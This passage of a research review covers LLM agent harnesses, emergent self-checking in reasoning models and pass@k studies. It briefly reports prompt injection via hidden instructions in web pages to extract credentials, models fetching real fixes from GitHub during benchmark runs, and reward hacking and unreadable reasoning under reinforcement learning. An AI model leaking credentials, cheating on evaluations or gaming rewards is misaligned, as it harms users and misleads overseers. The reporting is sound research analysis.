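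The harness does affect results, but how much depends on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other harnesses because it lacked one feature. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. But on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. Neither effect has much to do with planning or search.

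*EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, reports a larger gap. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of the tasks in OpenAI's harness Codex, 22% in Goose and 13% in Qwen Code. However, the Codex run used high reasoning effort and the Goose run used medium. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, passed 30% of the tasks in Codex at low effort and 39% at high effort, so much of the gap between Codex and Goose could come from the difference in effort.

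### Models trained in a particular harness

Even a perfectly repeated comparison can be hard to interpret, because developers often train a model inside a particular harness. The model learns that harness's tool names, editing format and error messages, so a lower score in another harness may mean only that the model is unfamiliar with it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the untuned models' scores varied far less.

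*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment in which a system called Polar ran reinforcement learning through unmodified harnesses. The same model gained 0.6 points when trained in Qwen Code, its developer's own harness, and 22.6 points when trained in Codex. The model probably already knew how to work in Qwen Code but had to learn Codex. If so, much of the apparent advantage of one harness comes from the model's skill at using it, and training can teach the model to use another.

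Ramp's result, a loss of 9.8 points for GPT-6.1 Terra, might therefore mean that the model's own harness contains something valuable, or that OpenAI trained the model to work in that harness. Retraining it in the plain command line would distinguish the two, but only OpenAI can do that.

Purpose-built tools may also suit some models much better than others. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three models in six harnesses. All three solved 34 tasks in common in OpenCode and 33 in OpenHands, but only seven in SWE-agent, the 2024 harness with the special commands. Qwen3-Coder solved more tasks than GLM-4.7-F in at least one harness (79 against 62), but fewer in all six (five against 15).

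### Weaker models, small memories and unfamiliar work

Harnesses help more when the model lacks something the task needs, such as enough context. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens, which a coding task soon fills. Managing the window's contents better raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a large window, the same improvement made little difference on two of three benchmarks. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the harness caused the gain, but it was compensating for a limit that most current models don't have.

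Cheaper models can also gain a lot from a harness. For *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), Naresh Jain had agents build the same web service ten times with a harness and ten times without. The harness supplied detailed specifications with examples of how to handle failures, and had the agent test its program against them. Separate software then ran 178 checks hidden from the agents. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) summarises the results. GPT-6 Sol passed every check in all 20 runs, but the harness raised its cost per run from $0.41 to $2.68. A cheaper model passed in three of ten runs without the harness and in all ten with it.

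Specifications with worked examples give the model information about the task as well as organising its work, so they may account for part of the cheaper model's improvement. The experiment covers only one service, but it shows that the same harness can be essential for one model and a waste of money for another.

The harness also matters in specialised work. *Harness-Zero* (2026) includes a chemistry task for which software repeatedly revised a harness to improve its performance. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 48% with the revised harness, up from 16% with mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58%, up from 33%. These gains are far larger than any in Liu and Han's coding tests. Training data contains a great deal of programming and probably much less of this kind of chemistry, so the harness could add knowledge that the models lacked.

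A harness can also hold a capable model back. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) compared a harness that prescribed a workflow with one that offered only a command line, optional notes and a running count of time and cost. On seven ordinary tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed every run with both harnesses. The eighth task involved a program that took 35 seconds to build, but the prescriptive harness stopped every command after 20 seconds. That harness passed one of four runs, while the minimal harness, which let the model choose the time limit, passed all four. Alfred and Bob designed the task to expose the fixed limit, so the result does not show how common such failures are.

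### Recursive language models

Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab defend harnesses on different grounds. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), they and Tim Kraska describe a harness that stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the model's prompt. The model receives only the question and writes code to read parts of the input, split it, and call a language model on the pieces. This let models handle inputs up to about 100 times longer than their context windows.

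Suppose a model has to count how many of 50,000 customer complaints mention a late delivery and also ask for a refund. Together, the complaints are too long to read at once, and a keyword search would miss many that meet both conditions. The model can write a loop that gives 100 complaints at a time to another model call, asks how many meet both conditions, and adds up the 500 answers. Each call is short and resembles tasks the model has seen in training, even though the whole input does not.

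In 2026 Zhang and Khattab argued more broadly that harnesses can help models generalise to problems unlike those in training. The complaints example shows how this could work. Training a model to read millions of tokens at once would be expensive, but a harness can split the problem into many that the model can already solve. The argument is weaker for tasks that are harder to divide, such as finding two distant passages that contradict each other.

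Their position is closer to Brown's than it first appears. The engineers supply an environment and a way to make further calls, but the model decides how to divide the problem, whereas Agentless fixed the division in advance. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to divide problems itself in this environment, which improved its results by 28% on average.

### Models that direct their own sub-agents

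In Rajasekaran's harness, an engineer decided to use three agents and what each would do. A model can also be trained to make these decisions. Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) to create up to 100 sub-agents at once and give each a part of the task. Moonshot said this cut the time to finish a task by up to a factor of 4.5 compared with a single agent.

Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train only the agent in charge, and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed. If it had trained them all together, it would have been unclear whether a failure came from the plan or its execution. Early in training, Moonshot also gave the agent an extra reward for working in parallel, because the agent otherwise tended to do everything itself, one step after another. Moonshot then phased this reward out so that the agent was rewarded only for success on the task.

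The engineers still decided to use sub-agents and provided the software to run them, but the model learned when to use them and how to divide the work. Moonshot's comparison with a single agent doesn't show whether this learned division is better than a good hand-written one. A matched test would compare the two using the same model and the same number of tokens.

Adding a second agent helps only if its judgement is good enough. *Harness-Zero* also tested a second agent that reviews the first one's steps and can replace them. When the weak Qwen3.6-35B-A3B played both parts without special guidance, it scored 12%, compared with 16% for mini-SWE-agent. The second agent replaced about two-thirds of the steps it reviewed and made the results worse overall.

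### What can move into the weights

Planning, dividing up a task and deciding when to check are choices about what to do next, so a model can learn them by trial and error, as reasoning models learned to choose their next steps in mathematics. Anthropic's experience fits this. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. Engineers responded by clearing the window and starting a new agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush, so the resets became useless. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) concludes more generally that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these go out of date.

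Developers can also transfer a harness's benefits deliberately, by training a model on work it did using the harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this harness distillation. The obvious way to do this failed on the chemistry task, where the model stayed at 12%. It had learned to call tools that existed only in the richer harness, and it used up its turns trying to call them after the harness was removed. Distillation can transfer a habit such as checking a result, but the model still needs a tool to do the checking.

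Other functions can't move into the weights at all. Software outside the model has to run the tests, because the model can only predict their output. The weights also don't change while the model works, so anything it must remember beyond its context window has to be stored elsewhere. Anthropic's hosted agents keep a permanent log of everything that happens, and if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues. A model can learn to decide which parts of the log to reread, but the log itself has to exist outside the model.

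Permissions have to stay outside the model for a different reason. In an early version of Anthropic's service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the passwords and access tokens for users' accounts. An attacker could trick Claude into revealing these credentials by hiding instructions in a web page or file. Training might make that less likely, but Anthropic moved the credentials to where Claude's code cannot reach them, which protects them even if an attacker fools the model.

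Liu and Han had to impose a similar limit to get valid scores. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so they discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model.

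## Where self-checking and backtracking come from

Engineers once wrote planning, checking and changing course into scaffolds, but reasoning models now take many of these steps unprompted. OpenAI said that o3's habit of testing a fast program against a slow one emerged from reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek said much the same about R1-Zero's habit of rechecking its work. The base models may instead have already picked up these habits from their training text, and reinforcement learning may have made them more common.

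### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* prints part of that model's attempt to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1.

The model squared both sides twice and got the equation x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then worked through the original equation again.

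Rechecking made sense because squaring an equation can create false solutions. With a = 3, the longer equation has four real roots, at −2, 1 and roughly −1.3 and 2.3, but only x = 1 satisfies the original. Adding all four roots gives 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. However, the printed excerpt ends soon after the restart, with the model squaring both sides just as it had before, so readers can't tell whether the pause led it to correct anything.

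DeepSeek also counted how often the model used words that suggest reflection. Three experts listed ten, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but", and the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interpreted the spike as a distinct change in how the model reasoned.

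A higher limit on answer length could also explain the timing. The spike came close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. This gave the model more room to start again, and long answers that the old limit would have cut off could now earn a reward. DeepSeek doesn't separate this effect from a change in reasoning, which it could have done by continuing a copy of the run under the old limit.

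The word counts also depend on answer length, because a longer answer contains more of almost every word. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that DeepSeek did not adjust for this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that on 500 MATH questions the average correct answer grew about eightfold, from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero. If the answers in DeepSeek's count grew by as much, the ten words became no more frequent per line of text.

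### The same phrases in the base model

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, already reflected before any reinforcement learning. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it inserted "awkward silence" as a kind of stage direction, then wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote "Aha!" before applying a trigonometric identity. Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected in some of their answers.

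To count such cases, they combined a keyword search with the judgement of another model, GPT-4o-mini, because each method made mistakes on its own. The keyword search, for instance, flagged an answer that used "check again" only as part of a plan to try the next number.

DeepSeek's description of its pretraining data makes the finding less surprising. The company says the base model was trained on a significant volume of written-out reasoning. It used only web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by models, but it noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Those answers probably came from older models without o1's training, because the base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1.

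A study by the company Essential AI, *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), looked for self-checking during pretraining. It used OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish copies saved at many points in training. The researchers gave 40 of these copies faulty chains of thought, added the word "Wait," and let each one continue. They planted the errors in some tests and used the model's own errors in others.

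In one example, a partly trained model had to find the input that would make a short program return two given words. The program reversed the order of the words, but the model first gave them in the same order as the output. After the researchers appended "Wait," to this answer, the model wrote that it had probably made a mistake, then swapped the words.

Each of the 40 copies took six tests, for 240 combinations. The models recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of them, and from at least one of their own errors in 154. They recovered more often as pretraining went on. One success is an easy standard to meet, and the researchers counted any correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned a mistake. They also supplied the "Wait," themselves. The study is therefore evidence that pretraining teaches a model how to respond when prompted to check its work, but it doesn't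 show that pretraining teaches a model to do so unprompted.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

DeepSeek interpreted the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues found that the way GRPO adjusts for answer length may explain part of the growth. In its usual form, GRPO adds up a term for every token in an answer and divides the total by the answer's length, so each token in an answer with advantage A and a length of L tokens has a weight of A/L.

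Suppose two wrong answers to a question both have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training discourages the long answer only a tenth as strongly per token, so over many rounds the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. For correct answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, the bias favours brevity, because each token gets +0.01 in the short answer and only +0.001 in the long one.

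Liu and colleagues fixed this by dividing by a constant instead of the answer's length. They also stopped dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. When they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using ordinary GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. The corrected version made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Answers grew under both versions while the reward was rising, so the bias accounts for only part of the growth.

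It is unclear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula that DeepSeek published treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by its length, but code can differ from a published formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, and all of them divided by length although PPO's formula does not. R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965. That difference is consistent with the bias, but it could also arise because wrong answers come mostly from hard questions, which take more work.

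### Four habits in Qwen and Llama

If reinforcement learning builds on what a base model already does, the same training should work better on some base models than on others. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They took two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and trained both in the same way on Countdown, a variant of the Game of 24. For example, a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

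Both models scored poorly at first. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%. Llama reached only 30%. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits that might explain the difference:

- **Verification** is checking a result, for example by working out a sum again.
- **Backtracking** is dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.
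- **Subgoal setting** is dividing the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining** is reasoning from the target. To make 32 with a 4 available, a player can look for a way to make 8 from the other numbers.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen did all four more often than Llama, and even than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training can reinforce only what a model sometimes does, so Llama may have had too little to reinforce.

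To teach Llama the missing habits, Gandhi and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed them, briefly fine-tuned Llama on these solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. When they instead fine-tuned it on empty chains of thought, or on chains of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, it stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help.

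Llama also did just as well after fine-tuning on examples whose final answers were all wrong. Since the examples contained no correct solutions, Llama must have learned from them how to work through problems. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened verification and backtracking, while the other two faded.

The team also tested whether a model could learn the habits from ordinary text. Verification and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. The researchers made one small training set from documents that contained the habits and another from documents that mostly lacked them. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets in the same format, so any trace of Qwen's style would be in both. After further pretraining on the set with the habits, Llama improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement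 learning, but it improved little after pretraining on the other set.

This is the strongest evidence that earlier habits affect what reinforcement learning can achieve, because the researchers changed the habits deliberately and kept most other things the same. But its scope is narrow, since Countdown rewards trying combinations and abandoning bad ones, and backtracking may matter more there than in other tasks. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to depend on other habits.

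Knowledge matters as well. Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model with reinforcement learning, and it averaged 6.8% on five mathematics tests. When they first gave it more pretraining on mathematical text, it averaged 20.7% after reinforcement learning. They didn't separate the effect of mathematical knowledge from that of reasoning habits.

### Where "wait" enters a model

Kou and colleagues tracked how often the word "wait" appeared in open models' answers to MATH problems across the models' training histories. They treated the word as practically absent below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, or one in 20,000.

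They found 18 zero-RL runs that began from a base model without the word "wait" and met their conditions for a fair count. The nine base models belonged to the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" remained practically absent in 17 of the 18 runs. Similar openings such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. The table compares some of these runs with models that acquired the word in other ways.

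| Model | Training | MATH accuracy, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9%, 76.0% | under 0.01, 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2%, 79.0% | under 0.01, 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8%, 89.5% | under 0.01, 3.25 |
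| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1%, 35.7% | 0.04, 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 65.8%, 76.4% | 4.95, 6.62 |

A model can evidently become good at these problems while almost never writing "wait". Two of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with nearly the same accuracy. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned by reinforcement learning and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens, while the DeepSeek model learned by imitating R1's chains of thought and wrote it about once every 300 tokens.

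Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement may have come from getting used to the prompt. The base model scored 16.9% before training in Kou and colleagues' test, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from it on the same problems by giving it the question alone, with no surrounding template.

Models often picked up the word "wait" by imitation. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, each starting from a base model that did not use "wait". Thirteen of them began using it, and the other, from NVIDIA, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

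OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, gives the clearest timeline because its developers released copies of the model from every stage of training. "Wait" was practically absent throughout the main part of pretraining. It appeared in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, when the developers added reasoning traces to prepare the model for later reinforcement learning. This timing doesn't show which documents introduced the word.

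Reinforcement learning could then make the word more frequent. In the released OLMo-3 run, its rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17 before falling to about 12. It also rose in the released run from MiMo, a model whose pretraining data included reasoning text. But the increase depended on the training recipe. When Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the rate fell to 0.81 times the original, compared with 1.58 times at the same step of the released run.

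Reinforcement learning can even remove the word "Wait." Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait," and it then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it had stopped using the word, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also nearly disappeared when the length limit was much higher. This matters because almost half the model's earlier answers had hit the original limit and received no reward, so training might simply have favoured shorter answers.

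General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the one exception to the pattern. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after reinforcement learning the word appeared about once in 3,400 tokens, mostly in real corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent, because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic text. In their own run from the same base, the word rose briefly above their threshold and then fell back, which fits this idea. The exception suggests that training can amplify a word even when it is extremely rare in the base model.

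That bears on R1-Zero, although the study ran reinforcement learning only on models of at most 32 billion parameters, not on V3-Base. Liu and colleagues give examples of V3-Base writing "wait" but don't report how often it did. Since V3-Base already used the word, R1-Zero's spike most likely came from training that made an existing behavior more frequent.

### The word and the act of checking

Counting the word "wait" is an imperfect way to measure self-checking, because a model can check its work without writing the word or write it without checking anything. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen at first commented on its attempts, noting for example that 8 × 35 was too high. Later in training it dropped the comments and tried one combination after another until one worked. The 17 runs without "wait" may contain plenty of checking that the count missed.

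The opposite happened in OLMo-3. On one problem that both versions solved, the base model used "wait" ten times, in questions such as "Wait, is that correct?" The final version used it 36 times, sometimes just to restate a correct value, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

To find out what "wait" signals, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic mistake, such as 17 × 6 = 112 instead of 102. The model continued both versions, and the researchers recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

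| OLMo-3 version | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The last column uses a measure from the psychology of perception:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the base model, z(47.1%) is −0.07 and z(19.9%) is −0.85, so d′ is about 0.77. A d′ of zero would mean the word was equally likely after correct and incorrect steps.

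Reinforcement learning made the model write "wait" more often after both correct and incorrect openings, but the increase was larger after incorrect ones. The word therefore became a better sign of an error, even though the model also wrote it after a quarter of the correct openings. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection to errors, but their test refuted this.

The test covers only planted arithmetic mistakes and records whether the model flagged a mistake, not whether it fixed it. Measuring actual revisions was difficult. When people labelled a sample of 60 OLMo-3 sentences, the estimated share that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over the course of reinforcement learning. When a language model labelled the same sentences, the estimate fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. Liu and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues also relied partly on a language model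 to identify reflection, so their counts call for some caution. Gandhi and colleagues' main result is more reliable because it is based on Countdown scores.

### Whether checking improves the answer

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when it reflected. They sampled 100 answers to each of a set of questions on which it sometimes reflected, then compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

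Reflection could still be useful. A model may be more likely to stop and reconsider when an attempt is going badly, just as people who visit a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. A fair test would compare an attempt that includes reflection with how the same attempt would have gone without it.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, came closer to this by tracking answers within a single chain of thought. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to mark every point where the chain reached a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such point as reflection and checked whether the answer changed.

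In over 90% of reflections, the model confirmed the answer it already had, whether right or wrong. For most models, less than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A high rate of confirmation is expected when most first answers are correct, since even a perfect check would leave those answers unchanged. The small number of wrong answers that were corrected is the more serious finding. But Kang and colleagues' definition leaves out checking before the first complete answer. If a model notices a slip in its third line and corrects it, they count it as getting the answer right on its first try. The study therefore doesn't measure how much self-checking helps in the middle of a solution, where R1-Zero's "aha moment" occurred.

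Checking a finished answer can work much better in other settings. Huang and Yang's loop, which uses a separate checking prompt, greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's olympiad proofs. The two results don't conflict, because the proofs were harder and the loop could repeat many times. They suggest that a model is not very good at recognizing that an answer it has just reached might be wrong.

Kang and colleagues also found that reflection is useful in training. They fine-tuned two small models on sets of chains of thought that stopped after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens in each set. Models trained on the longest chains scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra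 passages expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

Researchers call this unnecessary reasoning "overthinking". DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 overthinks simple questions, although the model generally spends fewer tokens on them than on hard ones. Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more on easy problems than on difficult ones, even though extra checks had the least to correct on easy problems. A reward for the final answer does little to discourage overthinking, because a redundant check doesn't lower the reward as long as the answer stays correct and fits within the length limit.

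Kang and colleagues tested a way to cut some of the redundant checking, by stopping a chain once it has produced enough plausible answers for the question. This saved 24.5% of the tokens but reduced accuracy by up to 2.9%, so a few of the skipped checks were evidently useful.

### Language mixing and gaming of graders

Reinforcement learning strengthens useful habits, but unwanted ones can also grow if they don't affect the reward. DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to a base model trained mostly on those two languages. In a test on a smaller model, the mixing got steadily worse during reinforcement learning. Adding R1's language reward stopped this and made the output more readable. The model did about as well in mathematics as it had without the reward, but slightly worse in programming.

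Kou and colleagues cite a related finding that o3 developed terms people found hard to read and used them more as reinforcement learning continued. An automatic check of the final answer does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable.

Reward hacking is another unwanted habit. When DeepSeek used a model of helpfulness as the reward, the reward kept rising while results on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek had not specified reward hacking, language mixing, or self-checking.

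### What "undesigned" can mean

DeepSeek did not prompt R1-Zero to check its work, and the reward did not depend on whether it did. In that sense, nobody designed its self-checking. But DeepSeek had trained the base model on text in which people, and sometimes other models, worked through problems and corrected themselves.

In the finished R1 and OLMo-3, by contrast, self-checking such as writing "wait" owes a good deal to developers who wanted the models to reason that way. For R1's first stage of training, DeepSeek chose examples that included reflection and verification, and annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering and might lead users to trust the model more than they should. OLMo-3's developers deliberately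 put reasoning traces into mid-training.

Reinforcement learning still determined which of a model's existing behaviors lasted. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, it kept backtracking and dropped backward chaining, though they had chosen neither outcome. Nobody set a target for how often OLMo-3 should write "wait", either.

To show that reinforcement learning can create self-checking from nothing, researchers would need a base model whose training text contained none. Gandhi and colleagues came closest with a Llama model that they trained on text selected to contain few examples of it, and that model improved little with reinforcement learning. But it had already gone through ordinary pretraining before it received the selected text, and its reinforcement learning lasted 250 steps on a single game, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400 steps on a wide range of problems.

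## Whether training adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

Reinforcement learning seems mostly to strengthen self-checking that a base model already does, and the same may be true of its ability to solve problems. A trained model might solve problems the base model could not, or it might only solve reliably what the base model solved occasionally. In the second case, a program that sampled the base model enough times and could recognise a correct answer would do just as well.

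Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. They reasoned that if training adds ability, the trained model should still be ahead after the base model has had hundreds of tries.

### Accuracy and coverage

Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each independent try, while model B always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. B leads on pass@1, 60% to 2%, but on pass@100 A is expected to solve about 87% of the problems while B still solves 60%.

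| Tries per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 50 | 64% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The curves cross at 46 tries. Model B is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but model A can solve more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues estimated pass@k with the usual formula, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), for c correct answers among n samples. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three samples, C(8, 3) = 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Treating the observed 20% as the true chance of success would give 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Unlike the formula, which is unbiased, this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

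### Base models catch up

The mathematics tests covered Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The trained versions came from open projects that had applied reinforcement learning directly to these base models. With one try, the trained models scored higher, in some cases by nearly 30 points. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook the trained models. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 tries. Programming problems and questions about images showed the same pattern, although most of those starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

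On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a block of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it during training. The first two columns of scores are for 821 competition problems that they kept out of training.

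| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Pass@256 on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The fall from 69.1% to 63.9% is about 43 problems, too many to dismiss as chance. But the claim that base models always score higher at large k is slightly too strong for these data. After 150 steps, the trained model scored a point higher than the base model on MATH, and models trained with three other algorithms matched or barely beat the base model on the competition problems.

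One comparison suggests that the test can detect new ability. A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought scored well above its base model at every k. Imitation can introduce solutions from a stronger model, while reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts.

Training probably causes the losses through the same process that produces the gains. It makes the approaches that earned rewards more likely and rare approaches less likely. A rare approach may be the only one that works on some other problem. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output as varied as the base model's, they recovered only part of the loss.

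Smaller tests from 2026 also found no sign that training added ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 tries. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries. Its trained version solved 19, none of which the base model had missed, so the team cancelled a planned longer run.

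### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

With enough tries, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a sample only if its reasoning, as well as its final answer, was correct and complete. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using a smaller reasoning model to judge the reasoning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data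 ended. The two models differed little on MATH and another contest set, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky answers, by manually reading solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small. Wen and colleagues used a judge that could cover far more solutions, ran it several times on each one and checked some of its verdicts by hand. The verdicts may still have favoured the trained model's fuller style, since an answer that skipped steps could count as incomplete.

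Luck also can't explain the programming results, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test. Wen and colleagues' objection therefore weakens the evidence from AIME but doesn't overturn the general pattern.

Their paper also explains how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning that leads to it. Suppose that 20% of a model's chains are sound, and that a sound chain gives the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 10% of the time. Then 26% of all answers are right. Under GRPO, a sound chain has an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.5, and a flawed one about −0.4. Training therefore favours sound chains even though the reasoning itself is never checked. The argument fails for problems on which flawed reasoning reaches the right answer as often as sound reasoning does.

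### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' own run lasted 450 steps on 2,000 problems, which may be too short for a model to discover much. NVIDIA used its ProRL recipe to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on more varied tasks. Like R1-Zero's recipe, ProRL used GRPO and periodically replaced the reference copy that limits the model's drift. NVIDIA reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed even after many attempts.

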